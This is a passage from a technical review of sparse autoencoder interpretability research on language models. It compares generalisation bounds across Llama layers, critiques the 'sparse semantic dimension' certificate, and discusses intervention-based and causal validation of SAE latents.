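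more than twice the original model's 5.29. Missing latents lower this limit. At layer 16, about 5% of sequences need one, which brings the limit down to 10.69 bits, just under the proxy's loss of 10.72.

### Differences between layers

The results for Llama-3-8B depend strongly on where the SAE is inserted. The last column gives the share of predictions where the unrestricted proxy and the original model have the same most likely next token.

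| Layer | Proxy loss (bits) | Bound with unlimited data | Sequences for the stricter version | Same top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15.71 | 26.29 | never | 0.8% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 19.32 | never | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 17.05 | never | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 12.52 | 450,000 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 10.72 | 150,000 | 46.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 7.17 | 10,000 | 67.0% |

At layer 20, the bound becomes non-vacuous even though the proxy's top prediction differs from the model's almost two-thirds of the time. A non-vacuous bound therefore does not mean that the proxy is a close substitute for the model.

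Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked how reconstruction error changes through the following layers. Errors at late layers were smaller to begin with, and the rest of the network amplified them less. On GPT-2 Small, the basic bound was nearly the same at every layer.

Part of Llama's pattern may come from the choice of $k$. The Llama SAE was trained with 192 active latents, and the evaluation kept only 64. At layer 30, doubling $k$ to 128 cut the required number of sequences from 5,008 to about 1,008. Attributing the pattern to the early-layer SAEs would first require a comparison at $k = 192$.

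### What the pool count measures

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, had proposed an earlier version in February. They define the sparse semantic dimension as

$$P\log\frac{ep}{P},$$

an upper bound on $\log\binom{p}{P}$, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the pool. It became non-vacuous at about 28,000 sequences for Gemma-2B and 55,000 for GPT-2 Small.

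For GPT-2 the pool contained 24,390 of 24,576 latents. The formula gives about 24,600, while the exact logarithm is about 1,090, because choosing nearly all latents amounts to choosing the 186 to leave out. The exact count would reduce this term of the bound from 7.0 to about 1.5 bits, which explains much of the improvement in the June version. (The February bound also omits the sampling error of $\hat q$, which the June version includes.)

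Both versions treat the language model and the SAE as fixed before the evaluation data arrive, so they account for the choice of pool but not for learning the dictionary. This is valid on fresh data. The uniform deviation bound, by contrast, had to account for fitting the dictionary to a sample, and the GPT-2 decoder alone has 18.9 million entries.

The February paper presents its dimension as an explanation of why language models generalise, and claims that a lower value guarantees a smaller generalisation gap. That does not follow, because for a frozen model Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap without using the pool. A larger pool count loosens the bound obtained through the SAE but leaves the model's actual gap unchanged. The exact count also falls to zero when the pool contains every latent, so it does not measure how simple the representation is.

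The same paper suggests using the number of active latents as a warning that an input is unlike the training data. The average rose from 52 on English text to 79 on random tokens for GPT-2, and from 60 to 78 for Gemma. The proposed alarm at 500 active latents would miss most random tokens. GPT-2 never exceeded 419 on them, and at most 16% of them could exceed 500 for Gemma, given its average of 78.

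### Different dictionaries with the same certificate

The measured losses depend on the SAE only through its reconstructions. The absorbing dictionary and the one with atoms for "starts with S" and "short" both reconstruct their activations exactly, so both proxies would have the same loss and no gap. Splitting a latent into two copies that each fire on half of its inputs doesn't change the reconstruction, and it affects the certificate only slightly, through the pool.

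A rotated dictionary with the same squared error may not have exactly the same proxy loss, because the later layers may be more sensitive to errors in some directions. Still, SAEs with very different latents can preserve the model's behaviour almost equally well. The BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens preserved it nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, although very few latents matched between the two. Subspaces that recur across seeds are consistent with this, since the individual atoms can change while the reconstruction stays nearly the same.

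Rare latents hardly affect the loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed from Llama's pool every latent that appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration data, about 14% of the dictionary, and the proxy's loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. But 89% of sequences now needed at least one missing latent. Because the bound applies a worst-case penalty of the full width to each of these sequences, it rose to 22.9 bits and became vacuous, even though the predictions had barely changed.

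A shuffling test shows that the proxies do depend on which coefficient goes with which atom. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used one fixed random permutation to reassign the coefficients to other atoms, leaving their values and number unchanged. The loss gap grew substantially for all three models. In the February version, which used a new permutation for every token, the gap rose to about 6.5 bits for GPT-2 and 8.5 bits for Gemma. They took this as proof that the guarantee depends on semantic alignment. The June paper is more careful and notes that an uninterpretable dictionary could fail the same way. On the round cloud, for instance, permuting the coefficients damages the upright and diagonal dictionaries equally.

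### Testing latents by intervention

A latent can be an excellent detector without influencing the model's output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two coordinates of the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect. More generally, two models can produce the same output for every activation that occurs but different outputs when an edit moves the activation outside that set, and correlations cannot distinguish the models at any sample size.

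The gradient of the output supplies the missing information. For a small edit $\Delta(x)$ of the activation $x$ and an output $F$, the average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^\top\nabla F(x)\big],$$

which takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues chose latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, using SAEs for four language models. When they switched off single latents, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and a linear probe in 17 to 35%. The probe's figures are below chance partly because a prediction of exactly zero counts as wrong, and the probe reads only the last token, where many of these latents never fire. The gradient has limits too. When the team pushed activations five times as far as a latent's largest observed value, its predictions were off by more than half in most cases.

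Tests of a latent's effect on the model's output can have error guarantees of their own. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests latents one ablation at a time and controls the false discovery rate whenever the researcher stops. On a task where GPT-2 small must work out which of two people receives something, 6 of 89 candidate latents passed at a 5% false discovery rate. Knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found none on the same data. Passing this test shows that the model's output on the task depends on the latent, but a latent that merges two features could also pass.

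In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal used interventions to check latents that looked correct geometrically. The audit used a small artificial model that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions, and TopK SAEs with 128 latents. Bal paired each feature with the latent whose atom had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, then presented the feature alone 500 times, recorded whether the latent fired, and measured the effect of switching the latent off.

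In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 pairs were causally inert, meaning that the matched latent never fired, but only one of the 17 had a cosine above 0.90, the paper's threshold for recovery. The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features were inert, includes all 17 and so overstates the result. In a repeat with deterministic training, which gives a cleaner comparison, 3 of 18 pairs above the threshold were inert in the poorly trained SAE and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998.

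All five cases have the same explanation. The artificial model stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. An atom aligned with one feature in a pair has an absolute cosine of nearly 1 with both, but the SAE allows only positive coefficients, so the latent fires for that feature and never for the other. Forcing a negative coefficient onto the atom steered the other feature very selectively. Matching by signed cosine would have ruled out all five matches. The well-trained SAE also reconstructed its activations accurately, so other latents presumably represented the two features counted as inert in the audit. The audit is best read as a warning against relying on absolute cosine similarity, or on an atom's direction without checking when its latent fires.

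Bal repeated the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 hand-written concepts. Since the true directions are unknown there, Bal estimated each one from eight prompts with the concept and eight without. Seven concepts had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those seven latents never fired. The exact confidence interval for that proportion, 1 out of 7, is 0.4% to 58%. The result for that one latent is also uncertain, because a latent that does not fire on eight prompts could still fire on up to 37% of such prompts.
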